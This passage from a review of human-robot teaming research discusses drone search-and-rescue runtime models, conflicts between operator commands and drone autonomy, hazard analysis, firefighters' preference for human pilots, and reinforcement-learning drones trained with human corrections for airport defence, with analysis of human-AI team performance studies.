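That last idea is sensible, but a slow response can mean that an operator is either overloaded or bored. An operator handling three sightings at once needs fewer interruptions. One who has watched empty water for an hour may have stopped paying attention, and fewer alerts would make that worse. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, want monitoring to capture both overload and too little stimulation. Response time alone cannot distinguish the two, but the number of open requests on the screen would help, because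 a slow answer suggests overload when many requests are open and boredom when the operator has nothing else to do.

In the execution step, people and drones both act, sometimes in close coordination and sometimes separately. The boat crew goes for the swimmer while one drone keeps its camera on the water and a second carries on searching in case someone else fell in. The extension does not reduce what the drones can do alone, so the search continues even if the operator leaves the screen.

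### Runtime models on a river search

Cleland-Huang and colleagues develop six runtime models for Drone Response. In a search with five drones, each with its own colour, the task model merges their state machines into one diagram and places a coloured token on each drone's current task. The operator sees that red and orange are searching, purple is watching an area, green is waiting with equipment to deliver, and blue has detected a victim. On a map, red and purple might look the same because both would be moving slowly along a bank.

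Blue's sighting sets off a second model, which determines when a drone should ask for help. The video software gives each object two scores. The confidence score is the probability that the software has classified the object correctly. The reliability score accounts for noise in the image and for differences between the scene and the software's training pictures. For example, the software might classify a log in bright glare as a "person" with 90 per cent confidence, but if the training pictures contained little glare, the reliability score would be low and the 90 per cent would mean very little.

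When reliability is low, the procedure is as follows:

1. The drone raises an alert and requests help.
2. If the operator is available, she watches the video and selects "confirm" or "reject".
3. The ground station sends her answer to the drone, which can then track the person or go on searching.
4. If she does not answer within the waiting period, the system logs a "human failure to respond" and responsibility for the decision returns to the drone.

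The first three steps use the human well, since people can often recognise a log that the software has never encountered. The fourth is more troubling. The drone has to decide with the same poor picture that led it to request help, and the record already blames the operator, though she may have been confirming a different victim at the time. Because responsibility should not exceed ability, the record should at least include what else was on her screen and how long she had to respond. Missing a swimmer is also far worse than spending a few minutes circling a log, so if she doesn't respond, a sensible default would be to keep the camera on the object and repeat the request.

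The alert model controls how many such requests reach the screen. Alerts that its rules mark as essential always appear. The rest have priorities from 1 to 5 and appear only if they don't push the total above a maximum. Suppose the maximum on the map view is four, and the map already shows alerts for a possible victim, a boat in the drop area and a low battery. A warning about mist can take the last place, while a lower-priority notice that the orange drone has finished its stretch of river has to wait. Both the people and the machine can change the rules during the mission. This makes the display more useful but harder to interpret, because the operator can't tell whether an empty corner of the screen means that nothing has happened or that the software has withheld an alert.

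Another model generates explanations of the drones' decisions. Whenever a drone changes its behaviour, it records the event, its response and the reason, and the ground station inserts them into a sentence template. In the mist, the operator would read that the blue drone found misty weather and descended by 8 metres because of limited visibility. She can then judge whether the descent was appropriate, and might know of a power line that makes it a bad idea. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) examines the tensions in designing such explanations for someone supervising several drones, who needs timely and detailed explanations to know when to step in but has more text to read with each one.

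The fifth model tracks what a human can usefully do at each moment and enables or disables buttons to match. The operator can request the blue drone's video while it is searching, but not while it is flying home with its cameras off to save power. Without this model, an operator could spend several seconds deciding on a command that the drone can no longer carry out.

### The tug-of-war problem

The sixth model covers cases in which a person and a drone carry out competing plans. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe how this could happen on a sunny day. A drone positions itself close to the river to get better pictures of the bank. Light reflecting off the water disturbs its sensors and makes its altitude fluctuate, which triggers a failsafe that lands the drone wherever it is, in this case in the river. The operator sees an alert and orders the drone to climb. The drone's software then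 takes over again and returns it to the better camera position, and the cycle can repeat.

They compare this with the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. In both, flight-control software used a wrong value for the wing's angle to the air and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The system was not designed to detect such a conflict, and the software overrode the pilots' efforts.

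Cleland-Huang and colleagues propose limiting the drone's autonomy, which would end the cycle over the river, but only once the system has recognised the repeating pattern of human and machine actions. This takes time because the pattern must repeat at least once. A drone that starts 10 metres above the water and descends at 1 metre per second reaches the river in ten seconds, so the operator may have to stop the first descent without the system's help.

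Switching off autonomy can also remove too much. The operator then has to fly the drone manually in glare next to a riverbank, perhaps while four other drones need attention, and loses failsafes that might be needed next, such as a return home on a low battery. In this case, it seems better for the system to suspend only the failsafe that depends on the disturbed sensor and bar the drone from its low camera position until someone clears it to go back.

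Four years later the same group came at conflicting plans from the opposite direction. Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, treat an operator's command as a request that the drone must check first, whether it arrives by voice, gesture or button. The drone may carry out the move only if four conditions all hold:

- It stays clear of the ground and obstacles.
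- It stays clear of other drones.
- It stays within set limits on distance and speed (for example, 1 metre sideways or half a metre up).
- The software has enough confidence in its understanding of the command, its own position, the terrain and the positions of nearby drones.

If the operator requests a move towards a steep slope, the software shortens the move along the same path until it is safe, or rejects it if no safe version exists. It keeps checking during the move and stops the drone in a hover if something changes. This would prevent many careless accidents. An operator standing far away can easily misjudge how close a drone is to a tree, and the drone may have a better map than she does.

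However, the fourth condition causes trouble in the sunlit river case. If glare reduces the software's confidence in the drone's position, the software must limit or reject manoeuvres, possibly including the climb that would save the aircraft. This check is most likely to overrule the operator when the sensors are poor, which is when her judgement is most valuable. She might still be able to take over fully with the radio controller, but she would then lose the protection of the other three checks.

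When the operator and the drone disagree, the 2022 remedy gives priority to the operator and the 2026 model gives it to the drone. Neither approach can be right every time, because the operator usually has better information in glare, while the drone does when it is behind a ridge that blocks her view. A safer rule would depend on which of them has good evidence about the particular danger, and would restrict a climb into open air less than a move towards something solid.

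### What has flown so far

Drone Response has flown on physical drones, and the team has demonstrated a defibrillator delivery as a proof of concept. The teaming features are less advanced. By 2022, Cleland-Huang and colleagues had built prototypes of their runtime models but had put only some of them into the full system. They describe their paper as a vision supported by examples. These include the joint decision about the flotation device and the tug-of-war in the glare, neither of which comes from a trial in which a crew and a drone faced that choice.

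Cleland-Huang and colleagues ran their formal user studies of the interfaces in the system's simulator. The screens are identical for real and simulated drones, and the researchers report that in their experience the findings have carried over to field tests. This suggests that people can read the display in the field, but it is weaker evidence that they will look at it in the rain with a siren going and somebody in the water. The researchers call for experiments in noisier and more stressful conditions.

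The command-checking model is at an even earlier stage. Nelson and colleagues tested it in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone. They introduced obstacles and confirmed that the software stopped or limited unsafe moves. The model does not yet account for wind, drift in satellite positioning or radio delays, which rescue drones would routinely face.

### Looking for hazards between person and machine

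A conventional safety analysis starts with failures of the aircraft, such as a dead motor or a lost radio link, so it can miss accidents in which every component works. Vierhauser, Al Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, set out to fill this gap for small drones that act by themselves under human supervision. They built "hazard trees", which break a general danger down into the conditions that could lead to it, and used them to identify where people interact with the system, what could make each interaction go wrong, and possible mitigations.

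The glare case shows how such a tree could work. The top event is a drone landing in the river. One branch leads down to the failsafe that lands the drone in place, and then to the operator's order to climb. That order could fail because the alert came late, the operator didn't know a failsafe was active, or the drone resumed its old plan afterwards. Recording only "operator error" would hide these causes, each of which needs a different fix.

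The research programme behind *Hazard Analysis* also had to deal with such hazards in practice. One arises when a person takes manual control. The position of the throttle stick on the radio controller may have no effect during automatic flight, but it does at the takeover. If the stick is in the wrong place, the drone can drop or shoot upwards. This is similar to the problem with the Nogales lever, but on a smaller aircraft. According to *HIFuzz* (2023), a paper on testing drones with unexpected human inputs, the developers responded by changing their take-off routine and adding alerts. The table lists this hazard alongside others from the group's work, with their mitigations.

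| Hazard | Example | Mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls don't match the aircraft at a takeover | The throttle stick is too low when the operator takes control | A different take-off routine and new alerts |
| The operator loses track after a change of mode | She thinks a drone is searching when it is flying home | A live display of every drone's current task |
| A decision rests on old information | She requests video after the cameras have gone off | Buttons that work only when the action is possible |
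| A command is unsafe or unclear | She sends a drone sideways into a slope she can't see | Software that shortens or rejects the move |

Vierhauser and colleagues checked how well their trees covered recent drone incidents and asked six domain experts to use them to identify hazards in planned uses of drones. They concluded that the trees covered a wide variety of situations well and stimulated thinking about safety. Six experts are enough to find out whether a method is usable, but the evaluation did not test whether projects that use the trees have fewer accidents. That would be much harder to measure because serious accidents are rare.

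### Requirements that nobody thought to write

A hazard tree can only contain dangers that somebody has thought of. *MOMUx*, presented by Olesk, Russell Bernal and Cleland-Huang in August 2026, describes a way to find others by letting teams make mistakes in a simulator. Several operators control a swarm of drones, and the platform records different kinds of data about their behaviour on a single mission timeline. The researchers then search the timeline for short events in which situation awareness or coordination broke down, and use each event to write a requirement, a statement of what the system must do.

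With 12 teams they found 35 such events, about three per team, and turned them into 24 new or clarified requirements. For example, two operators might each assume that the other is checking a sighting, so a new requirement could be that the screen shows who has taken charge of it. It is much better to discover this problem in a simulator than during a river rescue. However, the method depends on the simulator producing the pressures that cause real breakdowns, and the number of requirements doesn't show how many mistakes teams would avoid if designers met them.

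Mavridou and colleagues, from NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, instead collected existing requirements. They extracted 361 from 14 sources, including aviation and robotics standards and the 2020 paper on designing a rescue system with firefighters. They sorted these into six categories with 21 subcategories, discussed the result with five experts, and then tested it on 448 more requirements from 19 other sources. Of these, 412 fitted an existing subcategory, and the other 36 fitted one of the six categories but none of its subcategories.

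The second collection covers six fields, one of which is emergency and first response. Its profile there is unusual.

| Category | What the requirements concern | All fields | Emergency response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information sharing and awareness | Showing the state of the machine and the people | 70 | 10 |
| Control and coordination | Who does what, and how much the machine does alone | 62 | 9 |
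| Communication and decision support | Advice, explanations, alerts and displays | 131 | 3 |
| Safety and risk mitigation | Preventing harm and handling failures | 60 | 8 |
| Team performance monitoring | Tracking how well people and machines are doing | 21 | 1 |
| Team capabilities and authority | What the machine must be able to do, and limits on people | 104 | 30 |
| Total | | 448 | 61 |

Almost half of the emergency requirements concern basic capabilities and authority, and only 5 per cent concern communication and decision support, compared with 29 per cent across all fields. The gaps in the subcategories are more worrying. Mavridou and colleagues classified none of the 61 emergency requirements under notifying people of a mode change, monitoring human performance, recovering from failure, or overriding and shutting down the machine. These closely match what went wrong at Nogales. Across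 all six fields, only one of the 448 requirements concerned failure recovery and only four concerned override and shutdown.

The emergency figures come from just four sources, so another four could have produced a different profile. Mavridou and colleagues also left "human-machine teaming" out of their search terms for the first collection, to keep the focus on robots. But the neglect of failure and override appears across independent sources and fields, and they reasonably interpret it as a gap in how people specify such systems. The gap exists because designers describe what a machine should do when it works, and to write a requirement about its failure, they have to imagine in detail a situation they hope to prevent.

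The taxonomy could help fill part of that gap. Mavridou and colleagues divide the handling of a failure into stages: the robot detects the problem, the human typically chooses the response, and both carry it out. To choose well, the person needs to know the type of error and how serious it is. Over the river, "altitude sensor unreliable, landing in ten seconds" would give the operator something to act on, unlike a general fault alarm. Under one of the standards in their collection, warnings should also come early enough to give the person time to adjust. If the operator needs fifteen seconds to understand the situation, a ten-second warning is too short, however clear it is, and the drone needs some safe way to wait.

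All five experts considered monitoring human performance essential but difficult. A machine can measure how fast someone responds far more easily than it can infer what they intend or understand. This difficulty affects Drone Response, whose plan to adapt alerts to the operator depends on such inferences.

### Firefighters who want to hear from a pilot

Most of this work improves the operator's display, but crews in a burning building or a boat may want something simpler. Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues report in *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* that firefighters in Thailand often preferred to get updates through a dedicated drone pilot rather than rely on an autonomous drone alone.

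Their 2025 position paper draws on earlier research, interviews with Thai firefighting professionals, and field trials and focus groups that were still under way. It presents the results as themes and individual remarks, without giving the number of participants or describing how the trials worked. This is good evidence that some firefighters hold this view and why, but it can't show how common the view is or whether crews with a pilot perform better.

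One reason is trust. A coordinator explained that alerts from a drone's sensor data can be ambiguous, and that when they are, the team relies on a pilot to confirm and clarify them before acting. Firefighters believed they would feel more secure if a pilot interpreted complex data and put it in context. For example, if a drone detects a hot spot behind a door, a pilot who has followed the radio traffic can add that another crew has just opened a window on that side and the fire is likely to grow.

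The second reason is overload. In the trials, several firefighters found visual signals such as lights on the drone easy to interpret, while audio messages often added to the confusion. One preferred "a direct call from a human operator" to an automated alert that might leave out crucial context. Both are sounds in an earpiece, but a firefighter can interrupt an operator, ask which door, and get an answer.

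Boonyard and colleagues mainly propose better interfaces. They recommend that drones switch between sound, light and vibration to suit the conditions, and give short alerts in order of priority when noise makes detailed speech useless. For the person who may have to take control, they propose a dashboard that shows confidence levels for the system's data, countdown timers before a takeover, and warnings that reach more than one sense. They also want systems to combine sensor data with hand-drawn maps and local knowledge, which matter where digital maps are incomplete.

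These are reasonable proposals, and several resemble Drone Response's alerts and reliability scores. But they would mostly help the person at the control station, because a firefighter in breathing apparatus can't study a dashboard. The pilot tells the firefighter what matters, explains it, leaves out the rest, and notices when the firefighter is too busy to take it in, much as the alert and explanation models do for the operator. Designers could use the pilot's work as a specification for software, or they could keep a pilot in this role.

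Keeping the pilot has drawbacks. Assigning one to every drone would defeat much of the purpose of a system in which a few people supervise many aircraft. Human pilots also make plenty of mistakes. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres documented 51 human errors in 34 drone missions that a Florida task force flew over four days after Hurricane Ian in 2022, an average of 1.5 per mission. None of the errors directly caused an aircraft to fail, but errors did cause failures in completing missions or delivering their data.

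A compromise may be possible, because the firefighters' preference is mainly about who talks to them. Software could fly several drones while one person monitors their sightings and reports to the crews by radio, so the crews would still have someone to question. That person would need the reliability scores and explanations from Drone Response even more than an ordinary operator would, because the crew would hear any mistake from a person they trust. Boonyard and colleagues call for field trials comparing fully automated arrangements with mixed ones, and for longer studies of how trust changes. A trial could give some crews automatic alerts and others a human reporter working from the same drones, then compare how quickly they reached the victim and how often they went to the wrong place.

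## Training drones with human help to defend an airport

In Drone Response, people help during a mission, for instance by confirming a sighting. People could also help earlier, while the drone's software is still learning its job, which would be a direct way to develop the drone and the human as one system. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated defence of an airport against a hostile drone. Their results support the claim that drones learn faster when people correct them. They drew the broader conclusion that people and AI together outperform both human-controlled and fully autonomous drones, but the study did not measure whether a person still improves the drones' performance once training is over.

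### The simulated airport

Five blue drones and a ground radar defend a restricted zone against one red drone. The blue drones carry devices such as radio jammers and electromagnetic pulse generators. The blue team wins if any of its drones disables the intruder, and loses if the intruder enters the zone. A blue drone must come within 10 metres of the intruder to disable it.

The simulator treats the airspace as a flat map. No drone flies faster than 10 metres per second, so an intruder that starts 1,000 metres away needs about 100 seconds to arrive, and a defender that falls behind may never catch up. The defenders must therefore head for where the intruder will be. This is harder because the radar has a 5 per cent chance each second of missing an intruder within its range. Air-defence specialists advised on these details.

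Islam and colleagues used two versions of the attack. In the simple scenario, the intruder flies through three fixed points, 200 metres apart, on its way to the zone. In the complex scenario, it flies through one point that the simulator picks at random for each game, which makes its route harder to predict.

Islam and colleagues justify having a human involved with the example of an AI system that mistakes a routine police patrol near the airport for an intruder, an error that a person who knows about the patrol would catch. Neither scenario includes this problem, because the red drone in the simulation is always an enemy and disabling it always earns a reward. The person can contribute skill at interception, but not knowledge of who is flying and why.

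### How a person takes over a drone

The simulator runs on Cogment, the software behind El Moujtahid and colleagues' drone platform. *Human and Multi-Agent Collaboration in a Human-MARL Teaming Framework* (Navidi, Lustigman and colleagues, 2021) describes Cogment's basic design. Cogment treats both people and AI programs as "actors", and a central program called the orchestrator passes messages between them and the simulated world. Navidi and colleagues write that the approach significantly reduces human effort, but their paper contains no measurements of this.

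Several actors can share one drone in a fixed order of priority. At the bottom is the drone's policy, the learned rule that turns what the drone observes into an action. The operator ranks above it, and a takeover works like this:

1. The operator selects a drone on the map and clicks on a point for it to fly to (a waypoint).
2. Cogment transfers control of that drone from the policy to a program that follows waypoints.
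3. The drone takes the shortest path it can to the point, while the other four carry on by themselves.
4. When the drone has no waypoints left, control returns to the policy.

The operator always has priority, as in the 2022 remedy for the tug-of-war over the river, and the simulator doesn't check whether a command is sensible. The simulated airspace is empty and flat, so a bad command can at worst lose the game. The operator can also pause the simulation to think, which is impossible during a real attack. Cogment records what every actor does, so the drones can later learn from a takeover that rescues a game.

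### Reinforcement learning

The drones develop their policy through reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. The software takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers must specify what the software observes (the state), what it can do, and what it is rewarded for.

In the airport task, each drone's state consists of twelve numbers. Four give its distance from the intruder and from the centre of the restricted zone, each measured along two axes. The other eight are the same measurements from the two previous time steps, included because a single position doesn't show which way the intruder is moving. A human looking at the map can see all five drones, but a drone's state does not include the other blue drones, so it has no information about whether a teammate is already chasing the intruder or guarding the far side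 of the zone.

At each step, a drone turns either one way or the other. The reward is +1 if any blue drone disables the intruder and −1 if the intruder enters the zone.

The software has to work out which of its many turns led to that final +1 or −1. It does this by estimating a "Q-value" for each action, which is the total future reward it can expect after taking that action in that state. Later rewards count for less. With *r* for the reward at each step, the total is

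*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is 0.99 in this study. A win 100 steps away is therefore worth about 0.37 now. After each step the software compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the new state, and moves the estimate towards that sum. Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads back from the final moments to the earlier turns.

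Islam and colleagues used a version of this method called D3QN, which makes two changes. First, one neural network chooses the best next action and another estimates its value, because picking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to produce one that is too high. Second, the software estimates how good a situation is separately from how much better one turn is than the other, which helps when the intruder is so far away that either turn will do. The drones turn at random at first and increasingly follow their own estimates as training goes on.

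A drone turning at random rarely meets an intruder, so it could play many games before it learned anything from the +1. Islam and colleagues therefore added a shaping reward at every step, proportional to

*d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ,

where *d* is the distance between the blue drone and the intruder. A drone that closes the gap from 300 to 292 metres gets a small reward, and one that lets it grow by 8 metres gets an equal penalty. These amounts add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a drone gains almost nothing by repeatedly backing off and closing in again. Islam and colleagues cite a theorem that shaping of this type leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem strictly requires the discount factor in the formula, and theirs omits it, so the guarantee doesn't quite apply. In any case, the shaping encourages every drone to chase, and none to wait where the intruder is likely to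 come through.

### Learning from demonstrations

Even with shaping, the drones need thousands of games to learn. Demonstrations can speed this up by showing the software what a competent player does. The method penalises the software whenever its estimates don't clearly favour the demonstrated action. For a state *s* in which the expert chose action *a*ᴱ, the penalty, or loss, is

max over *a* of [*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *l*(*a*ᴱ, *a*)] − *Q*(*s*, *a*ᴱ).

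The margin *l* is zero for the expert's own action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose that the software estimates 0.5 for a left turn and 0.6 for a right turn, and the expert turned left. The loss is then

max(0.5 + 0, 0.6 + 0.8) − 0.5 = 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9.

Training reduces the loss by raising the value of the left turn and lowering that of the right. The loss reaches zero only when the left turn's value is at least 0.8 higher, so a small lead that the next update might reverse still produces a loss.

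This pushes the software strongly towards imitation, because a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and a single turn will seldom change the expected result by 0.8. But only 30 per cent of each training sample comes from demonstrations. The other 70 per cent comes from games the drones have played themselves, so the software also learns from its own experience and can end up better than its teacher.

Islam and colleagues compared two ways for a person to teach the drones. In a full demonstration, the person steers all five drones with waypoints from start to finish, and software converts the flights into left and right turns. In policy correction, already trained drones fly by themselves, and the person steps in only when they make a mistake. For example, if all five are chasing an intruder from behind, the person might send just one of them to a point between the intruder and the zone.

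In principle, correcting the drones has an advantage over giving them a full demonstration. A good player may never get into the awkward positions that the drones get into, so a full demonstration may not show them how to recover. Someone correcting the drones starts from those positions.

### What the drones learned

People and a simple hand-written rule won between 53 and 64 per cent of their games, but drones that learned without demonstrations did much better.

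| Who controls the blue drones | Simple scenario | Complex scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 62% of games won | 64% |
| A hand-written rule for chasing or intercepting | 60% | 53% |
| Trained drones, no demonstrations | About 90% | About 80% |

The hand-written rule and the trained drones performed worse with the random route, but the people did not. Islam and colleagues suggest that people had improved by playing more games.

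In the simple scenario, the drones needed about 3,500 practice games to win 90 per cent of the time. With 2,500 demonstrations recorded from a trained drone team, they passed that level in 1,600 games. Replacing 500 of these with human demonstrations made no significant difference.

The case for human help comes from the complex scenario, where 500 full demonstrations by people helped the drones about as much as 500 recordings of trained drones, and 500 corrected demonstrations helped them more than either. Drones that learned from corrections won more than 80 per cent of games after about 1,000 practice games and finished about 10 per cent above those that had no demonstrations. It is unclear how many practice games the corrections saved, because Islam and colleagues write in one passage that the unaided drones took 3,500 games to reach 80 per cent and in another that they took "5,000 or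 more".

They attribute the advantage to variety. The corrected demonstrations covered 4,116 more distinct points on the map than the trained drones' flights and 2,761 more than the full human demonstrations. The explanation is plausible, since a correction combines a drone's behavior with a person's. But the comparison includes only three sets of demonstrations, which also differ in other ways.

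The figure of 1,000 games leaves out the earlier training of the drones that people corrected. Anyone starting from nothing would have to do that training first, probably over thousands of games, so correction is better described as a way to improve a second generation of drones. The comparison with recordings of trained drones is fairer, because the recordings also depend on earlier training, and the corrected demonstrations still did better. However, recordings take no human time, and in the simple scenario, increasing their number from 2,500 to 5,000 and then to 10,000 improved the drones each time. Islam and colleagues did not test whether several thousand recordings would match 500 corrections.

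The statistics are also weaker than they look. Islam and colleagues trained each version five times, so comparing two versions gives 25 pairs of runs. Their test statistic can't exceed the number of pairs, yet they report 74.5 for the comparison of corrected with full demonstrations. They must have counted several points from each run as separate observations, which exaggerates the certainty. The difference may still be real, but five runs are a small sample.

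Finally, the training data contained only games that the blue team won. This sensibly excludes bad examples, but it also excludes every game in which a person interfered with drones that were about to win and made them lose. The demonstrations therefore can't show how often human intervention does harm.

### Did correcting feel easier than controlling?

After each round, participants filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire on a 21-point scale. They rated correction as less mentally demanding, less rushed, less effortful and less frustrating than full control, and rated their own performance higher with correction. Physical demand did not differ significantly, as expected, since both tasks consist of clicking on a map.

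The effect on mental demand was very large. If we compare each of the 11 participants' ratings for full control with each of the 11 ratings for correction, full control has the higher rating in about 113 of the 121 pairs. The differences in mental demand, effort and frustration would remain significant after a standard adjustment for testing six scales at once, but those in time pressure and performance would not.

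Still, the design leaves several explanations open because everyone did full control first and correction second, after 30 to 40 games of practice. El Moujtahid and colleagues acknowledge that the interface takes time to learn, and planned to add a practice period before collecting more demonstrations. If practice raised people's scores in the complex scenario, as Islam and colleagues suggest, it could also have made the second round feel easier. Having half the participants start with correction would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of correction.

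People were also asked to rate how demanding the task was "compared to the previous round", which makes little sense after the first round. After the second, a low rating could simply mean that the task had become easier, even if it was still hard. The two sets of ratings may therefore not be on the same scale.

The sample was also small, because only 11 of the 30 people who agreed to take part provided demonstrations and completed the survey. Those who found the game tiresome may have been more likely to drop out. Islam and colleagues recruited through computing students' mailing lists and industry partners, and 80 per cent of participants reported no familiarity with drone control or defence. Trained airport staff might win more games by themselves and correct the drones differently.

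Even so, correcting five drones is probably easier than controlling them, because a person correcting drones that already win 80 per cent of their games can often do nothing. The lower workload scores don't show whether that person is still contributing.

The high win rates don't show whether people and AI did better together, because Islam and colleagues tested each policy after training with no person involved. They do not report how often a person and trained drones won as a team. In the workload study, the "performance" that rose under correction was the participants' own opinion of how well they had done. Trained drones alone had already beaten people alone by a wide margin, so testing the claim that people and AI did better together would require comparing trained drones with and without a person.

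### How much advice, and from whom?

Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to making that comparison. They express the sharing of control as a simple rule. For drone *i*, the action is

*u*ᵢ = φᵢ × (human action) + (1 − φᵢ) × (AI action),

where φᵢ is either 0 or 1. Placing a waypoint in Cogment in effect sets φ to 1 for that drone. Because φ can't take a value in between, the rule never blends the two commands. This is just as well, because if a person wants to pass an obstacle on the left and the AI on the right, the average goes straight into it. The rule doesn't specify when the human should take over, which is the harder part of the problem.

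During training, Arabneydi and colleagues varied how much of the drones' learning came from an expert's advice. With 10 per cent, the drones learned faster and won more often than with none. With 20 per cent, they did better still, and results varied less between training runs. With 100 per cent, when the drones only imitated the expert, they did badly in situations that differed from their training. The researchers explain that these drones never had a chance to explore and find solutions for themselves.

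This advice came from two algorithms standing in for humans, a hand-written rule and an already trained AI agent. Arabneydi and colleagues planned to replace them with people later. They warn that human feedback can be inconsistent because of mood, motivation and bias, problems that an algorithm doesn't have. The results are good evidence that a learner needs both guidance and its own experience, but they don't show that 20 per cent is a good amount of advice when it comes from a tired operator.

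Arabneydi and colleagues included one real person in their testing, as an operator. They staged an attack in which three enemy drones approached five defenders. The two enemy drones nearest to the zone were decoys, and the third was the real threat. Without human help, the defenders were fooled by the decoys and lost, but they stopped the attack when the operator helped direct them.

This is the clearest example in either study of a person doing something the drones could not. But it is only an illustration, with one plotted run without the human and one with. Arabneydi and colleagues don't report how many times they tried it, how often the person succeeded or whether the person knew about the decoys beforehand.

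The drones probably made this mistake because a hand-written rule sends each defender after the closest enemy. The drones learn only how to chase the target that the rule assigns. An attacker who knows the rule can exploit it with two cheap drones. A better rule might have avoided the trap without a human, for example by using the danger level that the simulator gives each enemy's payload, which a defender's camera can detect at close range. The operator may be most useful against tricks that no designer has anticipated, but a single trick isn't enough to tell how often people would see through others.

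Arabneydi and colleagues also had 50 defending drones stop 100 attackers. They present this as a demonstration of human-AI collaboration because no human could have handled such an attack in real time. The result is better evidence for automation, because algorithms gave the advice during training. One person can manage only a limited number of drones, so an operator probably could not correct more than a few of the 50.

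### Do teams beat their better member?

Research on other tasks gives some reason to doubt that adding a person helps drones that already perform well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

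| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
| --- | --- |
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Team against the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| Team against the better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two tasks. People classifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone.

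The airport resembles the hotel reviews, since the trained drones win 80 to 90 per cent of games and people about 63 per cent. Some arithmetic shows why this is a difficult position for a human. Suppose that the drones alone win a share *p* of games, and that an operator rescues a share *r* of the games they would have lost but spoils a share *s* of those they would have won. The team then wins

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*.

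If the drones win 80 per cent of games on their own, an operator who rescues half of the losing games adds ten wins per hundred games, but spoiling one in eight of the winning games cancels that gain. At 90 per cent, rescuing half adds only five wins, and spoiling one winning game in eighteen cancels them. As the drones improve, the operator must intervene less often and choose the moments better. Estimating *s* would require data on harmful interventions, which are missing.

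Vaccaro and colleagues' average may not apply to drones, though. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. An operator who watches five drones and occasionally redirects one does something different. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their results leaned towards a gain but were too few to be conclusive.

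### The room for improvement

A team can only do better than its better member if the two fail in different situations. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals*, examine this for methods that combine a person's answer and an AI's according to how confident each is. They argue that once the correlation between the two sets of errors passes a certain threshold, no such method can beat the better member. With *e* for each party's error rate and ρ for the correlation, the chance that both fail is

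*e*ₕ*e*ₘ + ρ√(*e*ₕ(1 − *e*ₕ)*e*ₘ(1 − *e*ₘ)).

In the complex airport scenario, people lose 36 per cent of games and trained drones lose 20 per cent. If their failures were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both would fail in 7.2 per cent of games, and a perfect judge who always handed control to the right one would win 92.8 per cent. If the correlation were 0.5, both would fail in 16.8 per cent, and the judge would win 83.2 per cent, barely more than the 80 per cent the drones win alone.

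Nobody has measured ρ for the airport. Islam and colleagues plotted winning games and found that people and trained drones mostly flew in different parts of the map, which may reflect different strategies. But ρ depends on the losing games, which they did not plot.

The exact threshold deserves less weight than the general idea. Guo and colleagues' formula holds when both parties are about equally good and not much better than chance, which is not the case here. They also write that higher accuracy makes a gain harder to achieve, but their formula sets a more lenient threshold for more accurate pairs. Finally, they exclude interaction that produces new answers. An operator who moves one drone while four others continue creates a joint manoeuvre that neither the operator nor the AI would have flown alone, so a real team could in principle do better than the perfect judge.

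In practice, teams have fallen well short of that judge. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) analyses experiments in which people judged the sentiment of texts or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with an AI's advice. The teams achieved 21 to 38 per cent of the available gain, which is the difference between the better member's performance and a perfect judge's. If the same shares applied at the airport, and the person's failures were unrelated to the drones', a person would add about 3 to 5 percentage points to the drones' 80 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since these tasks have little in common with intercepting a drone.

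On all 23 questions the AI got wrong, people who had its advice did worse than people working alone. This result is more worrying for safety because the human is most needed when the AI is wrong. In a decoy attack, an operator who has watched the drones win game after game may assume they are chasing the right target.

Teams of people and AI can succeed at tasks where decisions affect later ones, as they do in the air. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared people using a conventional planning algorithm, a language model using the algorithm, and all three together. The full team scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the two pairs. Customer demand and deliveries were identical in every condition, so easier problems can't explain the gain.

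Practice may also matter more than the earlier average suggests. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that participants were told whether their decisions were right in only 10 of them. Teams tended to do better in those 10. The difference was largest when the AI also gave explanations. In those cases, the average effect was +0.30 with feedback, though the estimate was uncertain, and −0.31 without it. Explanations seem to help mainly when people can learn whether to believe them. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result.

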